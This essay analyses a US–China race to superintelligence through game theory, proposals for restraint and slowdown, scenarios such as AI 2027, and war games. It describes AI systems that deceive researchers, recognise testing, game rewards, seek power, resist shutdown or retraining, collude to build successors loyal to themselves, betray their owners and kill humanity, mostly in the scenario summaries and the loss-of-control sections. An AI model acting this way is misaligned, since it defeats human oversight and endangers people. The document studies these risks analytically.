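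The fourth step depends on how fast AI progresses. To give one state a decisive advantage, an AI would have to be far ahead of every other AI. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably require very rapid progress, perhaps because AI was improving itself. Researchers would then have little time to check whether the methods that controlled one system still worked on the next.

The fifth step is aimed at people who want to race to protect democracy. A race encourages governments to work quickly and in secret, which gives voters and legislators little chance to influence the result. Courts and elections might no longer restrain a president, a company or a group of security officials who controlled a system stronger than the American armed forces. Winning would therefore not guarantee that democracy survived, though an American victory could still be better than a Chinese one, since an American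 government might keep its institutions.

If these dangers are large enough, the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game in the RAND model. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. The threshold is very low because the example gives so little to a state that races alone.

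A rival may race anyway, as Katzke and Futerman's own example illustrates. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't, and that Chinese domination would be just as bad as extinction. Building it is then the safer choice for the United States, even though it puts all of humanity at risk.

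The danger of war can reverse this result. If the American project also had a 15 percent chance of causing a war as bad as defeat, the total risk would be about 23.5 percent, and the United States would do better to hold back. A treaty could also reverse the result by reducing the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20 percent to less than 10 percent. The reply is therefore a much stronger argument against unilateral restraint than against a treaty that both sides can check.

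Katzke and Futerman think states could verify compliance with such a treaty well enough. They draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see military secrets. Inspections are easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is separate from the rest of the economy, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because of its enormous data centres.

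The argument that a large data centre would by itself reveal a forbidden AI project was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the leading companies use similar chips to serve customers, train ordinary models and automate their own research. Patell and Guest say that rivals would have to verify both what a known AI system can do and that no other powerful system exists. The second is harder because it would require tracking most of a country's advanced chips.

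People who reject the first assumption can also avoid the trap. Someone who expects nuclear deterrence to survive might still want the United States to lead in AI to strengthen its economy or conventional forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that this differs from a race to superintelligence, though the Chinese government may still see it as one.

### How racing could lead to loss of control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues explain why it might happen. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, so a system that behaves well in training might behave differently in use. Leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring than they look. A system could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, because gaining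 resources and preventing people from switching it off are useful for almost any goal.

Racing leaves less time for safety research and draws money and staff away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes and for American and Chinese researchers to help each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was losing to a rival.

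A race can also leave the decision to whichever developer is least cautious, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five projects have each built the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 41 percent. A 2020 survey found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, though only a few developers could afford to build a leading model today.

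Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety, while a country in a close race could not risk doing so. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the United States would gain such a lead without provoking a war, and would then choose to use it for safety. They doubt that it would make that choice, because the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" but shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its makers intended. The American tests and reporting rules of 2026 are some evidence of concern, but they deal mainly with cyberattacks and incidents involving existing models.

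Armed forces have their own reasons to want AI that obeys orders, so military competition might lead them to fund some research on control. That research would probably focus more on problems that show up in military exercises than on those that appear only once a system is strong enough to resist.

The evidence that racing increases the risk is stronger than the evidence about how large the risk is. In the break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents knowingly broke rules to get a reward, but doing that takes far less ability than defying a government. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such AI need not be superintelligent, and people might still be able to stop it.

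Countries could reduce the danger without agreeing to slow down. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods needs no inspections, but in the RAND model it can encourage racing. If better methods reduced *c* from 30 to 10, racing would be less dangerous, and each country would then have a reason to race whatever the other did.

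### Credible promises by the leading state

The leading state could keep building powerful AI but promise never to use it to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest call this restraint. They claim only that it is plausible enough to compare with other options for the United States, not that it is the best one. The case for it is that it would serve American interests, because rivals who believed the promise would have less reason to attack American AI projects.

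One reason for rivals to doubt such a promise is that a state's intentions may change as domination comes within reach (the type-shift problem). Another is that a penalty strong enough to restrain the United States today might not restrain it once it had a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. For example, a $1 trillion fine would be about 3 percent of American annual output now, but only 0.03 percent if the economy had grown a hundredfold.

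Spending money to prove good intentions wouldn't solve either problem. An aggressive government would also pay to avoid an attack while it prepared to dominate everyone, and it would have more to gain than a peaceful one. The United States would instead have to accept penalties that apply only if it breaks its word. Public promises partly do this, because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to China and won the race, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that already dominated them.

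Patell and Guest suggest a stronger penalty that uses AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. The United States might try to seize them first, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at once. However, Congress would likely refuse to send enough chips abroad for their loss to be a serious penalty.

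The most ambitious idea is to make aggression impossible, for example by training every American model to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Today's developers can't make refusals fully reliable, and rivals couldn't easily check that no other version of the model existed. The refusal would also have to persist as each model helped design the next. A model that resisted any change to its principles might reassure China, but its developers would find it harder to correct if those principles turned out to be wrong, which could make loss of control more likely.

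Some weaker measures would be possible now. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons that AI helped design. Congress could also demand a greater say before the United States starts a war, but a bill proposed in 2014 covered only combat operations lasting more than a week, and an attack using advanced AI could be over sooner. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the current administration would resist limits built into AI models.

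No single measure would reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A real rival would be much easier to reassure, because it would not know whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it, or whether the United States would use it for conquest. In the earlier example, in which conquest is ten times as bad as war, a rival certain of the first two would attack unless it put the chance of American aggression below 10 percent. If it gave each of the first two a 50 percent chance, the United States would only have to persuade it that the chance of aggression was below 40 percent.

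Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American promises would only have to hold until then. All this favours making promises early, while uncertainty is still high. But some promises could themselves cause alarm. If the Pentagon suddenly announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, Beijing might conclude that the United States would soon have such weapons.

### Preparing to live with a rival's AI

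Two proposals, one by Mazarr and one by Frelinger and Mueller, aim to make the race less dangerous without stopping it. Mazarr's approach, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also monitor the other's progress closely and avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would make its data centres, power grids and other essential systems harder to disable. Mazarr presents this as the reverse of MAIM, the doctrine of mutual sabotage. He argues that Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on threatening to strike first.

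Frelinger and Mueller call their approach AGI Rideout, as in riding out a storm. It aims to avoid disaster through resilience and new defences, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win or slow the race. It relies less than Mazarr's proposal on a rival's promises and more on what the United States can do alone.

Under the RAND model, both approaches might help. Resilience makes coming second less damaging, which raises *B*. If *B* rises from 20 to 60 while *c* stays at 10, the gain from accelerating falls from 16 to 8, and each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Resilience can therefore make an agreement possible even if neither government becomes more afraid of AI.

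Both proposals would be most useful in a gradual competition. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and earlier in some fields than others, so that no single moment lets one country dominate. If he is right, a country that falls behind in one field will have time to adapt. If AI improved dramatically within a few months, stronger power grids might not protect the country behind, and a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep. Rideout does not assume a gradual transition, but its countermeasures would still have to keep up with the weapons they were meant to stop. Neither approach directly prevents a developer from losing control of its own AI, although Mazarr's programme includes alignment work.

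### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The plan depends on a joint system for regulating AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a contributor to the project.

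The two governments would ban runaway intelligence explosions and check that both were complying. Companies in several countries would keep improving their models slowly, so no single country or company would hold all the power. Rodriguez and Cox say the extra decade would give time to solve the alignment problem and keep the changes reversible, and that economic growth would still be extraordinarily fast. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies would publish almost everything about their work except the models' weights, so that outsiders could check it.

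An older proposal by four MIRI staff goes further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances until developers could continue safely, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of research.

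Limits on research could matter more over time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any moratorium could last indefinitely, because better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a forbidden project would need only about a thousandth as much after ten years. Inspectors who could find every large data centre in 2030 might miss a much smaller one in 2040. The openness in the AI Futures Project's plan would help inspectors, but potential cheats could also use it to learn which methods work.

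In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Epoch AI's average for that lead from 2023 to 2025 would allow a slowdown of about seven months, compared with ten years under the AI Futures Project's plan. Amodei's plan is easier to start because the United States could slow down that much without Chinese consent, but seven months may achieve little if alignment is hard.

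Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's argument vague. China might have better robots and the United States better models, so it is unclear which lead matters or how that lead would produce military domination. Bauschard also points out that Amodei is inconsistent, because he warns that AI might escape human control but assumes it would remain a controllable weapon when he discusses China. A defender of Amodei could answer that both outcomes are possible and that a government has to prepare for each.

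A leader that used up its whole lead would also have much more reason to start racing again. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear leader would pause despite a racing rival once *C* was above 1.4, but a state with no lead would pause only above 8.9. The lead would be hard to measure, too, since different tests disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking.

Opponents of a slowdown also question whether it is necessary. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", but people who favour faster AI development dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Much of the case for delay doesn't depend on disaster being inevitable. A stronger objection is that if superintelligence could cure diseases, many people would die during a ten-year delay who could otherwise have been saved. The AI Futures Project has to believe that the reduction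 in risk outweighs those deaths.

The political response has been discouraging for advocates of delay. Kokotajlo himself said the right policy was worth recommending even to an audience that probably would not listen. In September 2026, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, according to an NPR report that Rendall and colleagues cite. They note that his administration and other critics of regulation argue that it would make the United States lose ground to its competitors. The alert channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to later that month does not require either country to slow down. It could give officials some practice exchanging sensitive information about AI, but a treaty on superintelligence would need inspectors who could discover what the other side had withheld.

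## What published scenarios and war games describe

Nobody can run an AI race as an experiment, so analysts write scenarios and play war games. A scenario is a detailed story about one way events could go. A forecast puts a probability on an outcome, such as a 10 percent chance of war by 2030. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening.

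A scenario can be useful even if it never happens, because its writers have to decide who does what and when. For example, they have to choose how Washington responds to the theft of an AI model and work out whether that response would succeed, while an analyst can simply say that Washington would "respond".

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an AI race. They worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They drew on about 25 exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Their research group, the AI Futures Project, says it aimed for predictive accuracy but was describing one of many possible futures.

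The title misled some readers about when the writers expected AGI. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. Both can be true, because someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, can still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. He got many other things wrong, such as how effective AI propaganda would be. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the next four years, though Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo.

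Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027* and mentioned it in an interview. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know.

### From a stolen model to a committee vote

"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best models are six months behind OpenBrain's. The Chinese leader orders the country's AI companies to pool their research and builds a guarded data centre beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies think they can steal an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, so they have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one.

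In the scenario AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain shows American officials a new model, Agent-2, in February 2027. They are most interested in its hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president only adds security requirements to its contract. These come too late to stop China from stealing the model. Using an insider's credentials, the Chinese copy a small piece from each of about 25 servers at once, so that the traffic doesn't stand out, and finish in less than two hours.

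The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and American military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

By August, AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast as it would be with humans alone, and DeepCent's ten times as fast. The White House draws up plans to give other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain and to bomb Chinese ones. Diplomats consider a treaty, but American officials would rather increase their lead, and China's diplomatic approaches fail. Hawks in Beijing want to act against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips in American data centres.

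In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the latest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them and pursuing its own goals. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. European leaders demand a pause, and the White House puts officials on a joint committee to oversee the company. The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with inconclusive evidence and China only two months behind.

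### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, partly because its leader fears that American AI could overthrow the government. The president refuses because the United States is winning.

Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. In 2028 it convinces the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing about the United States. Both countries build robot factories and arm themselves heavily. In 2029 they agree to replace their AIs with a shared one meant to care about both nations. But the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, so neither state takes over the world.

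In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Researchers separate the copies of Agent-4, ask each the same questions, and get contradictory answers. OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds a weaker one that reasons in readable English. The company loses its lead as a result, so the president uses the Defense Production Act to close five rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent.

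China now fears that it will never catch up and considers war. Talks about a slowdown fail because neither government trusts the other or wants to be seen giving in. By early 2028, OpenBrain has an AI that its researchers believe they have aligned. The AI lays out three choices for the president: hold back and let China get ahead, race until the United States can crush China, or make a deal. The president chooses to race, hoping that China won't fight and that a deal will still be possible if it does.

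The AIs negotiate the settlement. China's model, which secretly doesn't care about China, offers to betray its owners in return for resources in space. The AIs publicly present the deal as a peace treaty, under which both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI. Neither country could then attack without first defeating much of its own machinery, which would solve the commitment problem. In about 2030, protests in China lead to a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. Countries then join a federal world government with United Nations branding and "obvious US control".

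Two changed committee votes would be enough to switch the story from one ending to the other. The endings also differ in how well alignment works. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain aligns a superintelligence within months while China fails to align its own, and the writers call their technical assumptions optimistic. That difference gives the United States control of the world. China falls because it has entrusted its security to an AI that betrays it, not because the United States disarms it by force. This is a possible way around nuclear deterrence, but it requires a rival to make a very large mistake.

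### War, a deal or effective surrender

The AI Futures Project concludes from the story that a race to superintelligence can end only in war, a deal or what it calls "effective surrender". It expects the leading country to gain a decisive military and technological advantage unless something intervenes. It also expects other countries to see this coming and ask for an agreement. If they don't get one, they may fight before they become helpless.

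If the leader's advantage keeps growing, the list covers most of what rivals could do. If it doesn't, they can also wait, since they might catch up by copying or find that their nuclear weapons still protect them. A state can also refuse a demand without starting a war, as North Korea has done for decades. The conclusion therefore assumes that a lead in AI can overcome nuclear deterrence. Even in the race ending, neither country clearly disarms the other, because both build better missile interceptors and harder-to-intercept missiles.

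The three categories can also overlap. In both endings, humans on at least one side misunderstand a deal that turns into surrender a year or two later.

### How the scenario compares with events up to December 2026

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) reports that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65 percent of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*. On one programming test, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85 percent, but the best model got 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

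At 65 percent speed, the one-year period in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence would lengthen, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The writers expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their personal forecasts had since become slightly earlier.

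Outside forecasters have also become less sceptical. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original project, had expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, one of its forecasters found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Astral Codex Ten credits the scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026.

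The geopolitical predictions are harder to judge because most of the dramatic events are set in 2027 or later. China's actual lag of about seven months and its 15 percent share of computing power are close to the story's figures. Some events happened earlier than predicted. The fictional government becomes alarmed about AI hacking in February 2027, but Washington was already responding to models with such abilities in mid-2026. By May 2027 in the story, British testers are uninformed about OpenBrain's unreleased models because the company is only required to show them models it plans to release. In reality, the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to withhold models from British testers.

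Other predictions look wrong so far. China had not merged its AI companies by late 2026, and Moonshot, Z.AI and Tencent were still developing separate models. No American company had a clear lead either. The AI Futures Project had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but found in February that the real gap was zero to two months. A close race among American companies would make it harder for one of them to become the company the government chooses to work through.

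In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, three American companies race each other as well as China. After a model is stolen, the White House puts security staff in all three companies, but each keeps racing because slowing down would mean losing to the other two. Having more competitors might prevent one company from gaining too much power, but it could also make the race harder to stop.

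The story differs most from reality in its diplomacy, with Chinese arms control proposals leading nowhere in 2027. The United States and China were holding formal talks on AI by September 2026, though nothing they have agreed rules out a similar race. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found that US national security agencies were more involved with AI by June, but that the government had not launched a formal AGI project.

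### Other scenarios and their assumptions

Some analysts have modeled how governments would act if nobody agreed to prevent dangerous AI, rather than describing a single scenario. If AI automates most of its own research, they expect the leading state to keep pulling further ahead until one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, humans lose control, or a lagging state starts a major war. They think this fast path should be easier to predict because access to the best AI would matter more than anything else.

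The same analysts find the future harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate research. Weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate wealth or manipulate voters on a huge scale. Their three outcomes don't include the deal in the AI Futures Project's list, because the analysts assume that governments will not cooperate. Their prediction that AI will outweigh everything else is also a strong assumption, since missiles and factories would still matter if fast AI progress left nuclear deterrence intact.

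*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, describes eight possible futures, three of which Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises. In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is more centralised and the United States pulls ahead, as it did after the Soviet collapse. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction brings governments together, and the world stops developing AGI. These futures depend heavily on how many developers succeed.

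*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, gives Europe a more central role. The scenarios vary in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control it, and each has two endings. In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data by late 2026. Washington and Beijing decide that AI won't give either of them a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades. AI models improved too quickly in 2026 for that timing to be right, but the scenario shows how a race could end without a treaty if both sides stopped expecting a decisive edge.

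One ending of "Plateau" is a calm period in which AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, a company releases a powerful open-weight model, and a research group removes its safeguards. Hackers use the modified model to attack businesses and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China all ban the publication of the largest models, but they can't recall the copies already online.

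The table compares the scenarios by what starts the trouble and what has to be true for the ending to follow.

| Scenario | Trigger | State response | End state | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Model theft, then signs of a deceptive AI | Washington keeps racing and refuses a pause | AI kills nearly everyone | Humans miss or ignore the warnings |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same | Washington pools computing power and builds a safer AI | World government under American control | Alignment works in the United States but not in China |
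| Incentive model, fast progress | AI automates AI research | Superpowers race, and a laggard may attack | One dominant state, loss of control or major war | AI outweighs other kinds of power |
| Incentive model, stalled progress | AI stops improving before it can automate research | Hard to predict | Hard to predict | Many factors still matter |
| "Cold War 2" | Many developers build AGI | American rivals use it to gain strength | A stronger China | AGI spreads widely |
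| "The New '90s" | A few developers build AGI | Other countries trail behind | American primacy | Development stays centralised |
| "The Corked Bottle" | A large AI malfunction | Several countries stop development | A world without AGI | Every important developer can be stopped |
| "Plateau", calm ending | A huge training run disappoints | Governments treat AI as one priority among many | AI as an ordinary tool | Progress stalls |
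| "Plateau", disorderly ending | Hackers misuse an open-weight model | Large powers ban publishing such models | Lasting cybercrime and distrust | Powerful models spread faster than defences |

Only three of these nine rows can end with one state clearly dominant. That proportion is not an estimate of probability, because writers choose scenarios to differ from one another, and a set of eight may include several unlikely ones. The sets are also not fully independent, because CFG consulted people working on other scenarios, including the AI Futures Project's. A government would do better to look for policies that help in several rows. Stronger cyber defences, for example, would make it harder to steal a model and would also limit the damage from a misused one. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, similarly advises governments to prepare for the full range of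 scenarios, including superintelligence within five years.

### What happens in war games

Scenario writers can make every character act as the plot requires, but the players in a war game make their own decisions and may do something the designers never imagined. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

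The AI Futures Project's game takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 players. The group's *About Us* page reports that it had run more than 30 versions, with players including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 in the group's own scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen it.

Most of the war games the AI Futures Project describes end with somebody building superintelligence. Sometimes governments do too little and the leading company ends up with the power, and sometimes the AI turns out to be misaligned. Players always launch cyberattacks. Some games include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The project gives no exact count of these outcomes.

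The results support the idea that people in a race readily turn to sabotage, but they can't show that such a race is likely. The game starts after a theft and a leap in capability, so a trigger event has already happened before the players make any decisions. The game is also weak independent support for the group's scenario, because its starting point comes from that scenario, which earlier games helped to shape.

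Intelligence Rising is an older role-playing game in which players lead governments and AI companies. In 2024 its developers reported on 43 games played over four years. Races were often destabilising, and good computer security mattered greatly. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and unexpected crises could change a game's course. These findings rest on what facilitators noticed and remembered, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

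RAND's exercises, including Two Moonshots, put every participant on the American side, so they are better suited to studying disagreements inside Washington than to predicting how a race would unfold.

A war game's rules can determine its result before anyone plays. If a game has a 10 percent chance of war in each turn, the chance of at least one war is 41 percent over five turns and 65 percent over ten. A designer could therefore make the world look much more dangerous by adding turns. A rule that lets cyberattacks succeed easily would encourage sabotage, and a rule that AI improves every turn would make superintelligence almost certain in the game.

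Referees can also overrule an unwelcome result. In an American exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and sank sixteen American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers put the ships back into play and restricted what Van Riper could do, and the American side won.

The choice of players matters for similar reasons. AI researchers may be quicker than generals to believe that a model is dangerous, but may know less about what an invasion of Taiwan would involve. Nobody dies in a game, so players may take risks that a real president would not. They may also find a dull compromise less attractive because they want to see how the story ends. Designers could test these effects by running the same game with different groups and rules and publishing every result.

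### Who would rule inside the winning state

If one state won the race, its government might not be in charge. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, holds power. The AI follows written rules, so whoever can change them controls it.

An ambitious member of the fictional committee could try to take over. For example, a chief executive with the right to give the AI orders might tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to one person. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this might not be illegal. To prevent it, their committee requires every member to approve changes to the rules and lets all members read each other's conversations with the AI. These safeguards protect people who aren't on the committee less than they protect its members from each other.

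The writers think that if the committee's members disagreed afterwards, neither side would have the AI to itself, and Congress could use the split to take back some control. If they united, or if one faction removed the others, they could end democracy and keep power indefinitely. They might not need violence, because a superintelligence could help them win elections.

On 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo also imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three leading AIs. About ten minds would then make almost every important decision, and nobody yet knows how to choose their values reliably. In one ending of a CFG scenario, a handful of companies control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. Rendall and colleagues point out that if nobody controls the AI, it could occupy the top of the hierarchy itself.

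A national victory could therefore leave most of the winning country's citizens with no more say than foreigners. The best protection would have to be in place beforehand. Developers could train AI to obey the law over any individual's orders and to refuse to help anyone secretly alter its successors. Congress and the courts could also have access to models as good as the president's, which would make them harder to deceive.

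### The choices of allies and middle powers

Countries such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea probably can't win a race to superintelligence, but some countries in their position have ways to slow it. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could withhold chips. That might delay a superpower for a few years, until it built its own supply chain. Britain and France could threaten nuclear retaliation, but they would struggle to say exactly which AI project would justify it, and carrying out the threat would be suicidal.

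The remaining option for many states would be to ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, which some analysts call the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. It would then have to respect its ally's independence, though no one could force it to. If each of these four conditions had an 80 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the wager would succeed about 41 percent of the time.

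Allies have some historical cause for worry. In 478 BC many Greek cities joined Athens in a league against Persia. When Naxos tried to leave a few years later, Athens besieged it and forced it to stay. The league's treasury moved to Athens in 454, and the allies' contributions increasingly looked like tribute. The allies kept some influence because Athens needed their ships and money, but a state with robot factories and superintelligence might need very little from its allies.

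For this reason, Forethought advises liberal democracies to use their influence while the United States still needs their help against China. They could ask for guaranteed access to the best AI or a share in controlling it. They would benefit most from a deal that gave them something physical, such as data centres on their own territory, because the United States could later ignore a written promise. Another proposal is for middle powers to form a coalition against superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers to join. They would avoid depending on a superpower, but they would need enough control over chips or trade to put pressure on the superpowers.

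In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend a different race, to adapt leading AI for use in government and the economy. They think middle powers can compete in this race and even lead it. The plan is sensible if competition is gradual and foreign models stay on sale, since a country that used AI well would be richer and might have more to bargain with. But if one superpower gained a decisive advantage, it could cut off access, and a country that depended on its models would struggle to refuse its demands.

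### Could such rule last?

Past empires lost power because they ran out of money, fought over the succession or faced rivals who copied their weapons. Superintelligence could make all three less likely. Automated factories would make it cheaper to stay in control. An AI could keep following a dead ruler's instructions and watch for anyone trying to build a competing system. In *AI 2027*, the treaty's AI puts its original purpose above any later order or attempt to retrain it.

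Lasting control would still require a very low risk of collapse each year. A regime with a 2 percent annual risk has about an even chance of surviving for 34 years. To have the same chance of surviving for almost 700 years, it would need to cut that risk to 0.1 percent. Rulers could disagree about what to tell the AI, or a faction could steal a copy. The AI could also misinterpret an instruction that seemed clear at the time, and its owners couldn't correct the mistake if they had built the system to resist all later changes.

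Limited domination, in which a state only stops others from building superintelligence, might last longer because people would have less reason to fight it. But the dominant state would also have to restrain its own future leaders, and no foreign power could help its citizens remove a leader who wanted broader control.

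## How rapid collapse is weighed against gradual competition

In most published scenarios, events over a few months determine the outcome, but many analysts expect AI to change the balance of power over decades. In a gradual competition, the United States and China would each lead in some fields, and other states would keep enough industry, allies and nuclear weapons to refuse their demands. To judge which path is more likely, forecasters have some evidence from 2026, a few historical patterns and the mixed record of their own past predictions.

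### The case for gradual competition

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan gave this view its best-known form in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. An invention has little effect until somebody turns it into useful products, companies reorganise around them, workers learn to use them and legislators settle the rules. People have to do most of this, so faster research doesn't speed it up much.

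*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and its use changed world politics at once. People could dispute a company's announcement of AGI, and it would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently the next day. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 percent a year. It transformed the world because that growth continued. At 2.5 percent a year, output grows about twelvefold in a century.

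Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which depends on what people allow it to control. A model might plan a battle better than any general, but it would control no troops until a government put it in command. They expect companies to keep AI under supervision because unsupervised mistakes are expensive, and they want regulation to reinforce that motive.

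The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a similar view of national power from history, arguing in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) that a country gains more by spreading a technology widely than by inventing it. Around 1900 Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically, partly because it trained far more ordinary engineers to use new machines. Ding told ChinaTalk that he concentrates on economic power because a country can convert it into military strength. There are also examples from war. Britain built the first tanks in 1916, but the German army made the best use of them in 1940.

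If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in models matters little. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, and most work for private companies, so Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any government could keep the important methods secret. Arbel and Tokson add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the race has no finish line. Landing on the Moon ended the space race, but a country that builds a better model still has to build the next one. They conclude that a state could win for good only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or frightening it into permanent obedience.

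Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last. Only a few countries have built stealth aircraft, and one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that engineers can't easily write down. An American advantage in chips could therefore outlast one in models, but rivals would have years to respond.

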